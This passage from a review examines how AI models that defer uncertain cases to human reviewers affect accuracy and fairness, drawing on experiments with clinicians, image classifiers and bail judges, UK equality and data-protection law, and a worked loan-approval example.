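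*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people behave the same way whatever cases they receive, as simulated reviewers do. It first checked which cases three deferral methods pass on. In a set of chest X-rays, the rarer of two classes made up 3.2% of the training images. When the methods deferred about 10% of all X-rays, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those in the rarer class. Reviewers can therefore see a very different mix of cases than the model does.

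The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 photographs of galaxies that one of the methods had deferred as smooth or not smooth. Participants correctly classified 72% of the smooth galaxies when half of their images were smooth, but only 62% when nine tenths were. They were also less accurate on non-smooth galaxies when most of their images were non-smooth. After a long run of identical answers, people who saw mostly one type were more likely to be wrong when they switched to the other answer, which suggests that they expected a more even mix and began to doubt their judgement. That explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, and the participants were non-experts who received no feedback.

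If loan officers behave similarly and the model defers mostly applicants who would default, the officers could approve some of them just because they had refused so many in a row. A model trained on the officers' earlier decisions would then estimate their accuracy incorrectly, because its own deferrals would have changed how accurate they are.

### How people respond when a model abstains

Simulated tests usually assume that people decide a deferred case just as they would have without a model. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, found that a short notice saying the model has deferred can change how accurate people are. They showed 198 people photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti and asked whether each contained an animal. A model had deferred on all of the images, but participants were told this about only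 some of them. They were right 61.9% of the time with the notice and 58.4% of the time without it. The researchers suggest that people concentrated harder on images they expected to be difficult.

Clinicians responded less well in an experiment by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The 259 clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. Each clinician treated three patients unaided and then six with a model's help. Half saw all the model's predictions. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of potentially harmful predictions, nearly all of which were wrong. The table covers only the diagnoses with potentially harmful predictions.

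| | Treatment accuracy | Treated without need | Needed treatment but did not get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Model shows its prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Model abstains | 55% | 41% | 42% |

When the model abstained, clinicians no longer gave the unnecessary treatments that its wrong predictions had caused, but they still left more patients untreated than when they worked alone. Their accuracy was also lower than when they worked alone, at 55% compared with 62%, but that difference was not statistically significant, while the rise in missed treatments was. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took an abstention as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though every participant had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their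 practice and by 2 points among those who had. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so experience with these tools may not explain the difference.

Loan officers might also read a deferral as a bad sign. The model defers 20% of group A and 30% of group B, so if this lowered the approval rate for deferred cases by ten points in both groups, the final approval rate would fall by two points for A and three for B. The gap would widen by one point even if the officers treated deferred applicants from both groups the same way.

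### Unequal effects of human review

Unlike those two experiments, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) compared groups of people. It used conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible labels for each case. The researchers recruited 600 people for three tasks: naming the occupation of a person in a photograph, naming the occupation described in a short biography, and identifying the emotion in a recorded voice. Some participants worked without help, some saw ordinary conformal sets, and some saw sets adjusted to include the true label equally often for every group.

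The researchers measured how much each kind of set raised the odds of a correct answer for each group, then divided the improvement for the most-helped group by that for the least-helped. A ratio of 1 means the sets helped every group equally.

| Task | Groups | Ordinary sets | Sets with equal conformal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation in a photograph | Age | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupation in a biography | Gender | 1.12 | 1.33 |
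| Emotion in a voice | Gender | 1.01 | 1.28 |

In all three tasks, equalizing conformal coverage across groups widened the difference in how much the prediction sets helped people answer correctly. For photographs, it increased the difference in average set size between age groups from 0.75 labels to 3.16, because the model needed longer lists for the people it found harder to classify, and a long list is little use to someone who has to choose one answer. With these sets, the odds of a correct answer rose by 37% for photographs of younger people and fell by 9% for photographs of older people, although the fall was not statistically significant. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing set sizes instead. For an abstaining model, the nearest equivalent is reducing the difference between groups in how often the model answers, since only a one-label set counts as an answer.

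The evidence from courts is about judges who see an algorithm's recommendation and can overrule it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) found that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The value of human review may therefore depend heavily on who does it.

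Judges may also follow the same recommendation more readily for one group than for another. Albright found that recommending lenient bail widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because judges varied in how closely they followed the recommendations. In the loan formula, this is a difference in $h$ between applicants whose files the model does not distinguish.

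### Neutral thresholds under UK law

A lender whose model defers more people from one group may face a legal challenge even if it applies one threshold to everyone. *Unequal Uncertainty* analyses this under the UK's Equality Act 2010, comparing abstention with an alternative called *selective friction*. Under selective friction, the reviewer sees every prediction the model makes, with a yellow flag on the uncertain ones.

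The Act separates two kinds of discrimination. *Direct discrimination* means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and it cannot be justified, with narrow exceptions. An uncertainty threshold probably does not count as direct discrimination, because courts have generally required a very close match between a rule and the protected characteristic, and a model's uncertainty also depends on data quality, conflicting features and how well the model fits.

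Indirect discrimination is the more likely claim, because it covers neutral rules that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A claimant would first identify the rule, which here is the threshold that triggers abstention. *Unequal Uncertainty* argues that sending members of one group more often into a slower process that depends more on the individual officer is enough of a disadvantage, even if they are not refused. The claim is stronger if the uncertainty comes from poor calibration that the lender could have corrected.

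The lender could still defend the rule as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, such as preventing wrongful refusals. It would need evidence that sending uncertain cases to unaided reviewers reduces errors, and that no less discriminatory measure would achieve that aim. *Unequal Uncertainty* lists recalibration, separate thresholds for each group and selective friction as alternatives. Separate thresholds could lead to a claim of direct discrimination.

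In the paper's hypothetical credit case, applicants with sparse or noisy credit histories wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. The paper argues that selective friction is easier to justify than abstention because it keeps everyone in the same process and preserves the information in the prediction. But it can also do harm, most troublingly when the model tentatively predicts that an applicant will repay and the officer refuses the loan anyway, perhaps out of prejudice or because the flag makes a favourable prediction look worthless. Overrides in the other direction could help applicants whom the model underrates, but the paper questions whether they usually do. In support, it cites the study by Angelova and colleagues as evidence about lenders, although that study is about bail judges.

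In the second hypothetical case, a judge receives a prediction of whether someone will reoffend. Judges in criminal courts normally decide without a model, so any use of one has to be justified by comparison with an unaided decision. Public bodies also have a duty to consider equality before and while using a system. In 2020, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex, and the claimant did not have to prove that it was.

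In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing only if the scores came with written warnings. *Unequal Uncertainty* compares this requirement to selective friction and repeats a criticism of the warnings: judges have little ability to evaluate the tool, and a score can influence them even when they know its limits.

UK data protection law gives organisations an incentive to involve a person in decisions. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may fully automate most decisions if they provide certain safeguards, including a way to contest the decision. These safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved, but the law is not yet clear about what counts as meaningful involvement. A lender could therefore add a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the model, avoiding the safeguards while still exposing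 applicants to the reviewer's biases. To discourage this, *Unequal Uncertainty* recommends recording the model's uncertainty, whether it triggered a flag, and the reviewer's reasons for agreeing or disagreeing.

### The risk of over-reliance

The main objection to selective friction is that people may follow an unreliable prediction once they have seen it, even if it is flagged. Bondi and colleagues tested both designs on the same images. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the averages they report.

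| | No prediction shown | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No notice of deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Notice of deferral | 61.9% | about 59% |

The bottom row compares abstention, on the left, with something close to selective friction, on the right. People did better when they did not see the uncertain prediction. But the researchers chose the images so that the model was right about exactly half of them, and they do not expect the result to hold for every dataset or type of user.

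Without a notice of deferral, showing the model's prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on images the model had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on the others. At those rates, showing predictions improves overall accuracy only if the model is right on more than 63% of the deferred cases. In the wider test set, the model classified 57.7% of the deferred images correctly.

That break-even point could also create a difference between groups. If a lender's model were right about 70% of group A's deferred cases and 55% of group B's, and loan officers responded as these participants did, showing them the predictions would raise their accuracy by about one percentage point for group A and lower it by about one percentage point for group B.

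Other experiments give less reason to worry about over-reliance. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people checking factual claims gave too little weight to a model's predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. The best policy was to automate the confident cases and send the uncertain ones to people with the prediction visible, but showing the prediction added a negligible benefit over just dividing the cases between model and person. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), a study of quiz teams, found that experts missed correct suggestions from a model more often than wrong ones misled them (3.9% of opportunities against 1.7%). When the experts and the model disagreed, the model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at indicating who was right, so a flag based on it would have been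 of little use.

These results weaken the practical case for selective friction more than the legal case. Keeping everyone in one process may still be easier to defend in court, but a lender with evidence like Bondi and colleagues' could argue that withholding uncertain predictions is necessary to avoid mistakes. *Unequal Uncertainty* acknowledges that the effect on decision quality is an open question and calls for research on whether flags lead people to override the model more often for some demographic groups than for others.

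### Delay

Deferral delays even the applicants who are eventually approved. If the model answers at once and a review takes ten days, the average wait in the loan example is two days in group A and three in group B. Applicants who wait may miss a purchase or take a more expensive loan elsewhere, and some will withdraw. If a third of deferred applicants withdraw and reviewers approve half of the rest, the final approval rates are 46.7% in A and 20% in B. The gap is 26.7 points, compared with 25 if nobody withdrew, although the reviewers treat both groups alike.

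Delay also distorts audits that cover only completed decisions. An audit done before the reviews are finished will show the 35.7-point gap among the cases the model answered. The same audit a few weeks later might show a gap of 25 points, even though neither the model nor the reviewers' standards had changed.

### Missing outcomes

Outcomes recorded only for approved applicants, which researchers call *selective labels*, make the error gap hard to measure both before and after deferral. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that a gap of zero among approved people does not imply a gap of zero among all applicants. Equal opportunity, which compares true positive rates, is an extreme case. If a lender approves 90% of group A's repayers and 40% of group B's, but calculates the rates only from the people it approved, both are 100%, because the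 repayers it refused are not in the data.

One remedy is to predict the missing outcomes, but this can introduce a false gap. Let $R_g$ be the share of group $g$ that the lender refuses, and $\varepsilon_g$ the average amount by which the predictions overstate repayment among those people. Valdrighi and colleagues show that

$$\text{measured base-rate gap}=\text{true gap}+R_A\varepsilon_A-R_B\varepsilon_B.$$

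In the version of the loan example with final approval rates of 50% and 25%, the lender refuses half of A and three quarters of B. If its predictions understate repayment by ten points in both groups, the base-rate gap will look 2.5 points larger than it is, because the lender relies on predictions for a larger share of B.

Deferral affects which applicants' outcomes the lender never sees. If reviewers approve 20% of B's 30 deferred applicants, the lender gets repayment records for 6 of them, and if they approve 80%, it gets 24. These are the applicants on whom the model most needs more data. If the model often defers a group's members and reviewers usually refuse them, the lender will get few such records, so the model may remain uncertain about that group and keep deferring its members.

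The records that do exist can also be misleading. Suppose 100 deferred applicants have identical files and half of them would repay. Reviewers interview them and approve 40, of whom 30 repay. The lender's records now show a repayment rate of 75% for such files. A model retrained on those records, with a confidence threshold of 0.7, would approve all 100 automatically, and half would default. Coverage would rise only because the 75% rate reflects what reviewers learned in the interviews, which is not in the files the model uses. If reviewers choose more skilfully in one group than in the other, the retrained model will be more overconfident about the first group.

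Valdrighi and colleagues propose an algorithm that encourages the lender to approve some people it would otherwise refuse, to learn their outcomes. In partly simulated data, the algorithm came close to the fairness and performance of a system that had access to every true label. With real loans, both the lender and the borrowers would bear some extra defaults.

Another approach uses differences between reviewers. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, faced the same problem in New York City, where courts observe pretrial misconduct only among defendants whom a judge releases. Judges were assigned almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants, and the researchers could estimate the average risk in each racial group from the differences in judges' release rates. They concluded that about two thirds of the difference in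 release rates between white and Black defendants came from the judges' decisions rather than from differences in risk. A lender could apply the method by assigning deferred files to loan officers at random. The estimates would be unreliable for any group that even the most lenient officers mostly refuse.
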